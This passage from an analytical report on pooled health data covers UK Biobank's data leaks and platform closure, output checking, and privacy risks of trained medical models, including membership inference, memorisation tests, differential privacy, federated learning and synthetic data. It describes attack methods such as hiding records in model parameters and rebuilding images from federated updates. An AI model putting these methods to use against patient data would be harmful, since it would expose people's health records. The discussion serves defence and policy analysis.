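| Downloads from the platform | Check files before they leave, by hand at first and later automatically |
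| Re-identification | Commission outside research jointly with other studies |
| Attitude to risk | Have the board reconsider how much risk of data loss it will accept |

Checks on files leaving the platform would probably have stopped both exports that the hospitals admitted to. The recommendation on old downloads is much harder to carry out, because an auditor who finds a folder empty cannot show that nobody copied the files first. Rocher points out that it is too late for data already posted online.

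### How identifiable is the data?

The committee and its critics disagree most about what "de-identified" means. The committee's chair, Bernard Taylor, told participants in the report's opening letter that researchers receive no directly identifying information, "nor any indirectly identifiable information", and gave rare occupations and free text in clinical notes as examples of what UK Biobank removes. Later in the report, the committee accepts that a determined person could identify a participant by combining the data with public information, though not easily. These statements contradict each other, because data that can identify someone when combined with public information is indirectly identifiable.

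According to an annex, UK Biobank does not give researchers participants' names, addresses, exact birth dates or NHS numbers, or tell them which hospital admitted a participant. By default, it also blurs the face in brain scans. But the annex does not list month of birth or dates of operations among the details withheld, and those are the quasi-identifiers that The Guardian used.

Some projects can also ask for each participant's location, either as a one-kilometre square or as a small census area. The annex compares the census area to the first three characters of a postcode, but these areas have only about 1,500 residents, far fewer than most three-character postcode districts. About one in twenty of the people UK Biobank invited took part, so an area might have about 30 participants, and sex and birth month alone would then single out nearly all of them. UK Biobank makes locations less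 precise in thinly populated places, but the risk of identification depends more on how many participants live in an area than on how many residents it has.

The annex also treats genetic data as a small risk in practice, because an attacker would need a matching sequence, already labelled with the participant's name, from another source. That is true of direct matching, but the annex leaves out the surname and genealogy methods.

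Rocher also complains that UK Biobank assured participants and the NHS from 2006 to 2021 that it would share only anonymised data. It now calls the data pseudonymised, which is more accurate. Louise Thomas, who studies medical imaging at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre that researchers cannot identify individuals, but the Guardian's result shows that this claim is too strong.

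The committee's most useful statement on the subject is probably that research on re-identification risk suffers from "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" (recommendation 8). It wants new research to take account of rare diseases, participants' social media habits and the latest AI models, and it names Anthropic's Claude and Mythos. Charles Swanton, a cancer researcher who uses UK Biobank data, suggested repeating the exercise regularly as models improve.

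This admission weakens the committee's risk assessment, which relied partly on an informed guess, without hard evidence, that re-identification was unlikely. Better evidence would not be difficult to get, at least for attacks by acquaintances. UK Biobank could ask 300 willing participants for two or three facts that a colleague might know, then have independent researchers use those facts to try to find them in the data. This would measure the success rate to within about six percentage points and cost little compared with the output checking system.

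The committee also saw "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. Until the incident, researchers could export a model's weights from the platform like any other result.

### The closure and the slow reopening

UK Biobank closed its platform on 23 April at the government's request. It stopped analyses in progress and emailed 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May, but it did not reopen then. Collins then promised a timetable in early June (*Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP*) and later announced a phased reopening from September (*UKB-RAP*, 2026).

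UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* set three conditions for restoring access. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the public bodies that supply health records had to approve, and each project and institution had to be up to date with its training, annual reports and data deletion. The last condition gave UK Biobank some leverage over the institutions that had never confirmed deletion but still wanted access.

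The platform had not reopened by the end of September, and researchers were still asking for news under Collins's announcement. On 22 October he reported that an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met the requirements, but the government and the health data bodies had not yet given their approval, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The staged reopening had begun or was about to begin by 26 November, when the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a briefing on it "with the dataset reopening". New applicants have had to wait longer, because UK Biobank stopped accepting applications for new projects and aimed to start again in late 2026.

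Collins warned that researchers who regained access would at first be unable to download any results. Manual output checks, with limited capacity, were to start later in the year, and automated checks by early 2027. The committee had originally wanted the platform to stay closed until output checking was in place. Reopening without downloads protects the data just as well and lets researchers continue their analyses, although they can't publish much until they can export their tables. UK Biobank also promised to withhold newly linked records, including GP data, until the checks work.

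The closure lasted about seven months in total, and UK Biobank extended every project by six months. Thomas described doctoral students and postdocs whose work had "ground to a halt", though few of them can have had much to do with the leaks.

#### Sanctions and the regulator

UK Biobank banned the Second Xiangya, Tongji, Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union hospitals, but may reconsider the bans on the last two when its investigation ends. It reported the listings to the ICO on 17 April, three days after the anonymous email, and later reported MUMDATA. On 29 April the ICO's criminal investigators opened a separate enquiry into whether anyone outside UK Biobank had committed an offence under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018. That section covers obtaining or disclosing personal data without the controller's consent.

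The ICO does not appear to have announced the outcome of either matter by early December 2026. A prosecution would be difficult if the suspects are in China. Any case against UK Biobank would probably depend on whether its security was adequate for the risk. Its 2025 agreement to keep GP records off the platform until it could check outputs might count against it, because the agreement suggests that UK Biobank and the NHS already thought the existing controls too weak for sensitive records.

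#### New guidance on genomic data

When the government announced the incident, it promised new guidance on the control of research data. On 2 July it published the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which sets out how organisations should make genomic data available to approved users. The guidance centres on the Five Safes, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026).

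UK Biobank already used the Five Safes, so the framework alone would not have prevented the leaks. UK Biobank counted the contract's security terms as its safe setting and its review of researchers' publications as its safe outputs check. A body can satisfy the checklist on paper in this way unless someone specifies which controls count. The guidance also concerns genomic data, while the tables on sale held mostly diagnoses and other health information. Whole genome sequences were the one kind of data that researchers had never been able to download.

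### What a contract can do

After the leaks, UK Biobank's contract gave the charity clear grounds to ban the hospitals and to demand that they delete their other copies. The contract named an institution for each project, so staff knew whom to write to within three days. A body that publishes its data for anyone to download, as Australia's health department did with its Medicare records, cannot do these things.

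But a contract binds only the people who signed it. In the two cases with a clear explanation, the person who exported the data had not registered with UK Biobank, so it had not checked or trained them. Their hospitals had promised to keep the data secure, but this depended on individual researchers protecting their passwords. UK Biobank has introduced multi-factor authentication in response to earlier alerts from the platform, but that does little to stop researchers from lending their accounts to colleagues.

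The risk of a leak also grows with the number of contracts. If one project in a thousand leaked its data, the expected number of leaks among 4,000 projects would be four, and the chance of having none would be about 2%. Vetting can make leaks rarer, but to avoid them altogether, a body that sends out thousands of copies needs its researchers, including doctoral students under time pressure, to be almost perfectly reliable.

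Breaches were also hard to detect. Institutions certified their own compliance once a year, and both warnings about data in China came from anonymous researchers. The contract already allowed UK Biobank to audit whether institutions had deleted their data, yet hundreds had not said whether they had. UK Biobank's main sanction was to withdraw access, which doesn't deter a temporary employee or an institution that has finished its project.

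Enforcement abroad depended on the goodwill of governments and companies. UK Biobank wrote to the hospitals and to Alibaba, and hired a Chinese law firm to issue takedown notices. It then asked the British government for help on 20 April, and by the next morning the listings it had reported seemed to be gone. The Chinese government also supported the removal. This worked, but a charity cannot count on two governments and a large company to help each time. The problem also extends beyond China, given the American university's suspension and the many leaks on GitHub.

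Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, draws the lesson that approval before access is not enough, and that a data body should also oversee how people use the data afterwards. This is right, but oversight is much easier on the body's own platform than on thousands of computers elsewhere, where it mostly consists of asking people whether they are complying.

Danesh makes the best argument on the other side. Researchers have published more than 18,000 papers using UK Biobank data, and he warns that restricting access does real harm that is rarely visible. Nobody notices the discoveries that researchers would have made with access. UK Biobank can hardly be blamed for relying on contracts in 2012, when the alternative was probably far fewer users. Its decision to keep offering downloads for almost three years after the platform opened is harder to defend, although UK Biobank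 says the platform was not good enough for most kinds of research until 2024.

The platform may still not be adequate for some AI work. Thomas points out that people who develop new ways to analyse medical images have to work with the images directly, and that a model can take months to build and run, which she thinks is unfeasible on the platform. She expects this work to stop unless there are exemptions. Imaging researchers therefore have one of the strongest cases for keeping their own copies, and UK Biobank will have to decide whether to give them better computing on the platform or continue to let them hold the data themselves.

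About 1,200 older projects still held downloaded data in April 2026, and the last of them will end in April 2027. The contract is still participants' main protection for those copies.

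## Is it safe to keep the records in and let only results or models out?

Releasing tables and ordinary statistics is reasonably safe, provided somebody checks them first. The main problem is that checkers are expensive. Trained models are harder to release safely because they can reveal whether a particular patient was in the training data. In recent tests, attacks that try to find this out worked almost perfectly on a small share of patients and hardly better than guessing on the rest. Differential privacy is the one defence with a mathematical guarantee, but it makes many models less accurate, probably most of all for patients with unusual conditions.

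### What a checker looks for in a table

Before a file leaves a secure data environment, a checker considers whether a reader could learn something about one person from it. Small counts are the obvious warning sign. If a table of HIV diagnoses by town and age has a cell with one person, neighbours may be able to guess who it is. Secure data environments therefore set a minimum number of people behind each figure, commonly five or ten.

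Averages and totals need another check, because one person can dominate them. Suppose ten patients cost a hospital £1 million and one of them had a £900,000 gene therapy. Anyone who sees the total knows roughly what that patient's treatment cost. Checkers also usually refuse to release the highest and lowest values in a group, since each may belong to a single person. Even a zero can reveal people's results, because if nobody tested in a district was negative, everyone tested there was positive.

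Regression results are much safer, because each coefficient depends on everyone in the analysis. The checker mainly confirms that patients outnumber coefficients by enough, typically at least ten. With as many coefficients as patients, the equation could reproduce every patient's result exactly. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme that sorts statistics into 14 families with shared risks, so a checker can treat a pie chart like any other table of counts.

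Two tables that are each safe to release on their own can reveal information about a person when compared, a problem called differencing. If one paper counts 41 diabetic patients at a clinic and another counts 40 after leaving out people over 95, readers can work out that the clinic has exactly one diabetic patient over 95. A checker can catch this only by comparing each new file with everything already released, including other teams' work, and no environment has a satisfactory way to do that.

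### The cost of checking, and SACRO

UK Biobank's estimate of 80 full-time checkers is about one for every 60 researchers who use its platform in a month. Checking can also be slow. Smith, Albashir and colleagues wrote in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, the final report of a British project that ended in 2023, that checks could take more than ten days in busier environments, and usually longer for machine-learning files.

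The SACRO project built free software to shorten the checking of results. A researcher types "acro" in front of the usual command for a table or regression. The software produces the result, runs the standard tests on it, marks the cells that fail and offers to blank or round them. The researcher can fix the table immediately or write a note asking for an exception. A human checker then reviews the results, failures and notes in one viewer and decides whether to release the results. A pass means only that the file has met the minimum tests.

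The project kept a human in charge because fixed rules block some safe results and let some unsafe ones through. Preen and colleagues describe a table showing that nobody born without a particular organ had cancer of that organ. A strict rule against zeros would block it, although it reveals nothing. DataSHIELD, an older system, does without human checkers by restricting researchers to approved commands, which limits what they can study.

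The Grampian Data Safe Haven, a secure environment in the north-east of Scotland, tried SACRO on files from past projects and judged it as accurate as a human checker. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one site and the report gives no error rates. Adoption has been slower than the project hoped. Smith and colleagues expected most British environments to have the software by the end of 2025. Several large ones have adopted it, including Public Health Scotland and the SAIL Databank in Wales. But DARE UK, the public programme that funds the work, reports that a follow-up project installing it in another environment had compatibility problems with the versions for R and Stata, two common statistics packages.

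UK Biobank's planned airlock has the narrower task of using AI to judge whether a file contains results or participants' data. Deciding whether a genuine table of results identifies a participant is a different task.

### Why nobody can read a model file

None of these tests works on a trained model. Foresight has 243 million parameters, and a checker would learn nothing by reading them because no single parameter corresponds to a patient or a diagnosis. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) reported that these environments generally had no mature process for checking trained models and relied on manual checks that were probably inadequate.

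Some simpler models expose patient data more directly. A support vector machine, a common method for sorting cases into two groups, normally stores some of its training records in the model file, so anyone who opens the file can read those patients' details.

A dishonest researcher could also use a large model to smuggle records out. In 2017 Congzheng Song and colleagues showed that someone can hide training data in the least significant digits of a model's parameters with almost no effect on its accuracy. Using one byte of each parameter, a model of Foresight's size could carry about 240 megabytes. Guarding against this takes little effort compared with the harm of a leak. The environment can round the parameters before release, which destroys data hidden this way, or have its own staff retrain the model from code they have read.

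When researchers are honest, the practical approach is to test a model by attacking it before it leaves. SACRO's tools for this need little expertise. Staff describe the model in a short text file, and the software runs its most informative attacks and writes a risk report. Smith and colleagues had already helped three of their five partner environments assess models that researchers wanted to take out. They could predict well which models built from decision trees were needlessly risky. The risk of these models was only weakly related to their accuracy, so a researcher could often choose a safer one and lose little accuracy.

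They said they could not yet do this for more complex models. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* likewise calls the checking of models "very much a specialist activity". DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) begin with steps to take before a project starts, which makes sense, because otherwise a team could work for a year before learning that its model can never leave the research environment.

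### How a model reveals who was in its training data

Membership inference relies on a model's tendency to be slightly more confident about records it trained on than about others. The attacker trains some reference models with the target's record and some without it, and notes how confident each group is about that record. The attacker then gives the record to the real model and checks which group its confidence resembles.

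Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured how well this works for each patient, where earlier studies had reported averages over a whole dataset. They used seven sets of real clinical data, including X-rays, mammograms, heart traces and emergency department records. For each they trained 200 models, every one on a random half of the patients, so that about 100 models had seen any given record and 100 had not. The success of the attack on one record is then

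Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) ),

where μ₁ and σ₁² are the mean and variance of the confidence of the models that trained on the record, μ₀ and σ₀² are the same for the models that did not, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is an AUC, like the scores for Delphi-2M. Here it gives the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that was not. If the two means are one standard deviation apart, the score is 0.76. If they are three apart, it is 0.98.

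Averaged over all records, the attacks looked little better than guessing. But every dataset contained a few patients on whom they were nearly perfect, and there were many more such patients with larger models. On a collection of skin photographs, the attacks scored 0.95 or higher on no patients with the smallest model, one in 10,000 with a larger one, and one in ten with a large model first trained on millions of ordinary pictures. The large model was also much better at diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues suspect that some trade-off between accuracy and privacy is inevitable, since a model has to fit unusual cases closely to do well on them.

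Patients from small groups were overrepresented among the most exposed. Among the riskiest 1% of emergency department records, those of patients on Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common as in the full dataset, and Black patients' records were 31% more common. Among the riskiest mammograms, images with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common, although the models were trained to judge breast density and were not given the cancer findings.

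In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) removed the traces of age, sex and race from what a model learned from chest X-rays. This narrowed some gaps in diagnosis between age groups but made no difference to membership inference, which depended on how unusual the patient was and how complex the model was. They left a large pretrained network unchanged and trained only a small final part on the patients. A simple final part and a more complex one were about equally good at diagnosis (0.772 and 0.766), but 1.4% of patients had an attack score of at least 0.9 with the simple one and 59.6% with the complex one. Using a simple final part is probably the easiest protection available, and the result supports what Smith and colleagues found for decision trees.

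#### Is membership a secret?

An attacker needs the target's record, or much of it, before starting, and someone who already has a patient's X-ray may not need to know whether a model was trained on it. Knolle and colleagues partly answer this objection. With the emergency department data, the attack still worked on some patients when the attacker knew only basics such as age, sex, the reason for the visit and vital signs. They also attacked two publicly available X-ray models using only an ordinary computer and one existing model for reference, and scored 0.61 and 0.65 on average.

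How much membership reveals depends on the dataset. Being in a national hub reveals almost nothing about a person, because nearly everyone is in it. But if a model was trained only on cancer patients, an attacker who learns that someone is in the training data learns that they have cancer.

Suppose a hospital releases a model trained on X-rays of 5,000 cancer patients from a city of 500,000. An insurer that holds an X-ray of everyone in the city tests whether each person's was in the training data. With the complex model in Askari and Golnari's study, the attack caught 12.4% of members while wrongly flagging one non-member in 1,000. At those rates, the insurer would flag 620 of the patients and 495 other people, so 56% of those flagged would be patients. With the simple model, the attack caught 2.9% of members, so the insurer would flag about 145 patients and the same 495 others, and only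 23% would be patients. Either result would be bad for the people flagged, including those flagged wrongly.

### Can a model repeat a patient's history?

Language models sometimes memorise and reproduce passages from their training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-2 to produce 604 such passages, some with people's names and contact details. A model trained on medical histories might likewise reproduce more of a patient's record if someone typed in part of it.

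The most careful test of this so far is *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025). The team chose EHRMamba2, which learns from sequences of medical codes much as Foresight does, because it was trained on MIMIC-IV, a set of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Approved researchers can obtain these records, so the team could compare the model's output with the real histories.

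The test closest to a real attack gave the model the start of a patient's history, with any mention of the sensitive condition removed, and sampled many continuations. The condition counted as disclosed when more than 30% of the continuations contained it. The table gives the results for mental health diagnoses, which about 6% of the patients had.

| What the attacker typed in | Patients flagged | Flags that were right | Share of affected patients found |
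|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0 | – | 0% |
| First 10 codes | 8 | 89% | 0.4% |
| First 20 codes | 11 | 73% | 0.7% |
| First 50 codes | 202 | 72% | 11% |

Someone who already has 50 of a patient's codes can sometimes learn one more, possibly important, thing about that patient, while someone who knows only the patient's age learns nothing.

A correct guess does not prove that the model memorised anyone, since a good doctor would also guess correctly from 50 codes. In one case the model predicted HIV after a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is a reasonable medical inference. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations for a 48-year-old whose record showed little more than a history of falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested for memorisation by changing the patient's age and running the prompt again. If a prediction disappears when the age changes slightly,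 the model has probably stored something about that individual. In the cases they show, predictions stayed similar for people of similar ages, which suggests that the model had learned a general pattern.

Their other tests were mostly reassuring. Membership inference on 10,000 patients found no significant difference between those in the training data and those outside it. Tests on patients with a diagnosis found nowhere else in the data gave two worrying results, but in both the rare code itself, such as one for dependence on sedatives, practically identified the sensitive condition. Tonekaboni and colleagues also single out people over 85, about 5% of the data, because any leak about them would be easier to trace to a person.

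All this evidence comes from one fairly small model and one hospital, and Knolle and colleagues' results suggest that larger models would do worse. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) found limited but measurable leakage from Llemr, a language model adapted to answer questions about records from the same hospital. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) argues that an assessment should consider both what a model can reveal and how easily an attacker could get the information needed to prompt it. By that standard, the main risk again comes from people who know the patient or already hold part of the record.

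It is also unsafe to share embeddings, the lists of numbers in which a model summarises a scan, in place of the scans. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) found that embeddings from several pretrained models could be used to link scans of the same person at high rates, even with only two to five scans per person, though one of its two datasets had only 69 people.

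### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much anyone can learn from a released result about whether one record was in the data. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one of them includes a particular record. A training procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible finished models,

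Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of *e*^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon, or the "privacy budget") means stronger protection. To achieve this, the training software limits how much any one record can contribute to each model update, then adds random noise to the combined contributions.

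The definition puts a ceiling on what an attacker can conclude. Someone who starts out believing with probability *p* that a person is in the data can end up, ignoring δ, with a probability of at most

*p e*^ε / (1 − *p* + *p e*^ε).

| Privacy budget | Ceiling, starting from 50% | Ceiling, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| ε = 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| ε = 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

An ε of 1 is a real constraint. An ε of 8, a common choice in machine learning, promises almost nothing on paper.

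Defenders of large budgets point out that this is the upper limit for an attacker who knows practically everything except the one fact in question, and that real attackers do much worse. *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023) calculated the risk that someone could rebuild a training image from a model. For a large collection of scans and an ε of up to 8, the risk was below 0.05% even in the worst case. For about 10,000 skin images and an ε of 20, it was over 20% in the worst case but under 1% against a slightly weaker attacker. So a large budget can be a sensible defence against reconstruction, but it is a much poorer one when the secret is whether a person's record was in the training data.

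The guarantee also applies to a unit the developers choose, which may not be a person. Knolle and colleagues protected single records and found that attacks weakened as ε fell, but at an ε of 1 some patients' scores were still above the ceiling because they had several records. In the worst case, a patient's ε is the ε for each record multiplied by the number of records. The mammogram collection has about 18 images per woman, so an ε of 1 for each image could mean an ε of 18 for a typical woman. Hubs should insist on budgets per patient, even though these need more noise.

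### What private training costs

Google's VaultGemma, with 1 billion parameters and an ε of 2, was the largest language model trained from the start with differential privacy when it was released. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) compared the model with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B (ordinary) | GPT-2 1.5B |
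|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers estimate that training it with differential privacy set its performance back by roughly five years. But when they tested about a million samples of its training text, they could not detect any that it had memorised, while every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some.

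Health data bodies would find it hard to copy the way VaultGemma was trained. The noise added to protect privacy does less damage when it is spread over more records, so VaultGemma's training processed about 518,000 sequences of text at each step. A hospital with 50,000 patients has far too few. The privacy guarantee also covers only one sequence of 1,024 tokens, perhaps 700 words, and the notes on a patient with a long illness are far longer.

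The loss of factual accuracy is the most worrying part for medicine. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained an existing model further on Wikipedia articles written after its original training, asked it to write about the same topics, and checked the claims with software. On articles about AI, the version trained without differential privacy got 37.7% of claims right. The private versions got 33.8% right with an ε of 16 and 31.6% with an ε of 8, which is slightly below the 32.9% of the original model that had never seen the articles. When the private models had failed to learn a fact, they wrote something false instead of leaving it out. They learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the data.

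The same study found that private training did not damage what the model already knew. A developer can therefore teach a model general medicine from public text without adding noise, and use differential privacy only for a later round on patients' records, where the model needs to learn common patterns more than individual facts. This seems reasonable for most uses, but it won't help where the rare facts are the reason for using the records.

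Image classifiers lose much less performance under differential privacy. In 2024 Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained models on more than 190,000 chest X-rays, and the average score fell from about 0.90 to 0.87 with an ε of about 8. Knolle and colleagues, who cite similar results, are optimistic about differential privacy in medicine, although one team member told Physics World that hospitals have not widely adopted the tools.

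#### Small groups

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the output. If only five patients in a dataset have a disease, limiting the effect of each one also largely hides the disease. In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that differentially private training reduced accuracy most for the groups with the fewest examples. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that it added little unfairness by age or sex, but saw some sign that accuracy fell more for difficult diagnoses.

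People in small groups are the most exposed without protection, and with it the model probably loses the most accuracy for them. No choice of ε solves this problem, but more records do, because it is harder to single out one of 570 patients with a rare disease than one of five. This is one of the stronger arguments for national hubs. The differences between groups also suggest that a hub should report accuracy and attack scores for each group before it releases a model.

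### Federated learning

In federated learning, each hospital sends a coordinator only updates to the model, so there is no central copy of the records to leak. A hospital can also drop out at any time. This may be the only kind of pooling available to organizations that cannot agree on who should hold the data.

Training models while keeping the records in place has produced useful results. In 2021 a group of 20 institutions in several countries trained a model to predict how much oxygen Covid-19 patients would need. Its average score was 16% higher than that of models trained at single sites. In 2022 Sarthak Pati and colleagues reported a model for outlining brain tumours that had learned from 6,314 patients at 71 sites. Few hospitals see enough of these tumours to train such a model alone. The model was 33% better than one trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that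 surgeons can target.

The model updates that hospitals send can reveal the records, however. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu and colleagues rebuilt training images almost exactly from such updates. The attack works best when an update comes from one or a few images, and it is harder when each hospital trains on many images before sending an update. Hospitals can also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the coordinator see only the sum of all updates.

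None of this protects the finished model. Knolle and colleagues note that membership inference works on a federated model as it does on any other, because the attacker needs only the model's predictions. Outputs also become harder to check. According to Smith and colleagues, some statistics, such as medians, are difficult to check reliably unless somebody can see the pooled data. Federated learning lets members keep their own records, but they still have to decide whether the model is safe to publish.

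### Synthetic data

Synthetic data consists of invented records that a model generates after training on real ones. A good set has the same patterns as the original, so researchers can in principle use it freely. It can also train other models. The Delphi-2M team trained a second model only on artificial life histories generated by Delphi-2M, and reported that it scored about 0.74 on real people, compared with 0.76 for the original model.

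A synthetic data generator is itself a trained model, so it can leak in the same ways as other models. In 2022 Theresa Stadler and colleagues tested several generators and found that people with unusual records often remained exposed. Where the synthetic data did protect them, it had lost some of the patterns that make such data useful. Nobody could predict which people would be protected.

Developers of synthetic health records often offer a privacy score as evidence of safety. *CEHR-GPT* (2024), for example, reports four kinds of attack on a generator of patient histories, with results similar to those of earlier generators. It uses a rule of thumb that any score below 0.333 means low risk. Such scores are averages, and Knolle and colleagues' work shows that an average is a poor guide to the risk for the most exposed patients. *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving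 synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation*, on gene activity data, takes the better approach of trying a range of attacks on each generator and reporting the most successful one. Anyone releasing synthetic health records should do the same for individual patients.

Synthetic data works well when nobody relies on the results it produces. The Simulacrum, an artificial version of England's cancer registry, lets researchers write and test their code before staff run it on the real records and return the results. OpenSAFELY's dummy data serves a similar purpose with even less risk, since it only needs the right columns.

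### Combinations for releasing models

A model can be shared without being published. Delphi-2M was sent to Denmark for testing, where the people who could have attacked it were already under supervision. Data bodies could by default treat weights as personal data that moves only between controlled places. This would be consistent with EU data protection law. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant.

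A hospital that wants to use a model on its own patients could also query it remotely while the weights stay in the environment. This prevents anyone from searching the weights for hidden records. It doesn't stop membership inference, which can work with a single query, so the operator needs to know who its users are and log their queries.

In 2021 Georgios Kaissis and colleagues combined federated learning, secure aggregation and differential privacy to train a model that recognises pneumonia in children's X-rays. Attacks that recovered recognisable images from unprotected training failed against the protected version, which was somewhat less accurate. For a model that anyone can download, this combination, or differentially private training in one place, is the best option available, and it suits tasks with large image collections and common diseases. For a disease-specific model built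 from a few hundred patients, it is safer not to let the model out.

No combination of safeguards has yet made it safe to publish a large language model trained on doctors' notes. The notes are full of rare facts, which a model may memorise during ordinary training. Privacy-preserving training discards these facts.

Foresight differs from both. Knowing that someone is in its data reveals little, so the risk to test for is that a user types in the part of a patient's history they know and gets back a part they don't. Tonekaboni and colleagues designed their tests for this kind of model, and NHS England could have them run inside its own environment before anyone applies to take the weights out.

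## Do these bodies spread control over data or concentrate it?

Pooled health data has reached thousands of researchers in dozens of countries, including many with little money. It has done less to close the gap between large and small AI developers, because the large ones also have far more computing power. Control over a pool tends to go to whoever holds the only copy or the only legal power to grant access. Several of the biggest pools also depend on an American company to run their systems.

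### What small developers gain from shared data

A hospital that shares a million labelled scans still has them, and a hundred companies can train on them the same day. Economists call this property nonrivalry. Jones and Tonetti (2019) use it in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* to work out who should own data. Their example is software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer. Competing developers would all have better models if each could train on every hospital's images instead of one hospital's. A hospital may still not sell its images widely, because the law prevents it or because it fears that buyers will take its business.

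In the simplest version of their model, *N* firms each make a product, and each unit they sell generates a unit of data. The data that a firm can use is

*D* = *αxY* + (1 − *α*)*x̃NY*,

where *Y* is the output of each firm, *x* is the share of its own data that it may use, *x̃* is the share of other firms' data that it may use, and *α* is the importance of its own data. A firm's output is *D*^*η* times its number of workers, so *η* measures how much data matters.

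If ten firms may use all their own data and *α* is one half, each has 0.5*Y* to work with when none of them share. When they share everything, each has 5.5*Y*, eleven times as much from the same sales. With *η* at 0.1, and counting the extra data that extra sales generate, each firm would produce about 30% more.

Jones and Tonetti find that firms that own data use too much of it themselves, with too little regard for privacy, and may sell too little of it to others. If a government sharply limits firms' use of data, people gain privacy but may lose more from the drop in output. In most of their simulations, the result is close to ideal when consumers own the data and sell it to every firm that wants it. In a later article, *Consumers should own their data*, they add that a company's exclusive hold on its customers' data hinders the competition that drives innovation.

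In Jones and Tonetti's model, consumer ownership of data avoids hoarding, which seems to favour data trusts and cooperatives. However, the model assumes that consumers cannot promise to sell to only one firm. That is probably true of a million patients acting separately, but a trustee acting for all of them can quickly sign an exclusive contract. An intermediary could therefore bring back the hoarding.

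### Data without computing power

Extra data is worth most to a developer with the computers to train on it. Jones and Tonetti cite research suggesting that big data has lowered the cost of raising money for large firms relative to small ones, which makes the large firms larger. They also cite a study finding that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data.

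Suppose the value of a developer's model is the square root of its data multiplied by its computing power. A small firm has one unit of each, and a large firm has ten units of data and a hundred of computing power.

| Situation | Small firm | Large firm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses only its own data | 1 | 31.6 | 31.6 to 1 |
| They pool their data, so each has 11 units | 3.3 | 33.2 | 10 to 1 |
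| They keep their own data, and a public hub gives each another 100 units | 10.0 | 104.9 | 10.4 to 1 |
| They pool their data, and the small firm also gets 10 units of computing power | 10.5 | 33.2 | 3.2 to 1 |

Pooling cuts the large firm's lead to a third of what it was. Once both firms have the same data, only the difference in computing power remains, which leaves a ratio of 10, the square root of 100. Sharing more data cannot reduce that ratio further.

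The public hub also cuts the ratio to about 10, but it adds 9 to the value of the small firm's model and 73 to the large firm's. Whether the lower ratio or the wider gap matters depends on the market. The small firm is now a serious supplier if hospitals buy several products for different uses, but it still sells nothing if they all buy the best one.

The square root also assumes that data can stand in for computing power. If a developer needs the two in fixed proportions, the value of its model equals the smaller of the two amounts. The small firm then stays at 1 after pooling because it cannot process more data, while the large firm goes from 10 to 11. Large language models are closer to this case. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that a developer makes the best use of additional computing power by increasing the size of the model and the amount of training text in about equal proportion.

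Medical models are closer to the first case so far. Foresight needed only a small cluster of processors, which many universities could afford. Small teams can therefore benefit a great deal from pooled health records, whereas pooled text mostly helps companies that can already pay to train on it. This may change if bigger medical models prove much better, as they did for skin photographs.

Bilateral deals probably concentrate data more than any pool does. OpenAI, Google or Perplexity was the buyer in 33 of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues collected.

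### Who uses UK Biobank

UK Biobank says more than 22,000 researchers in over 60 countries work with its data. About three-quarters of registered researchers were outside Britain, according to *UK biobank*, a paper on its role in Covid-19 research. One in five successful applications came from China, according to a Guardian analysis reported by The Independent. China also publishes at least a fifth of the world's scientific papers, so this share is about what one would expect if access did not depend on an applicant's country.

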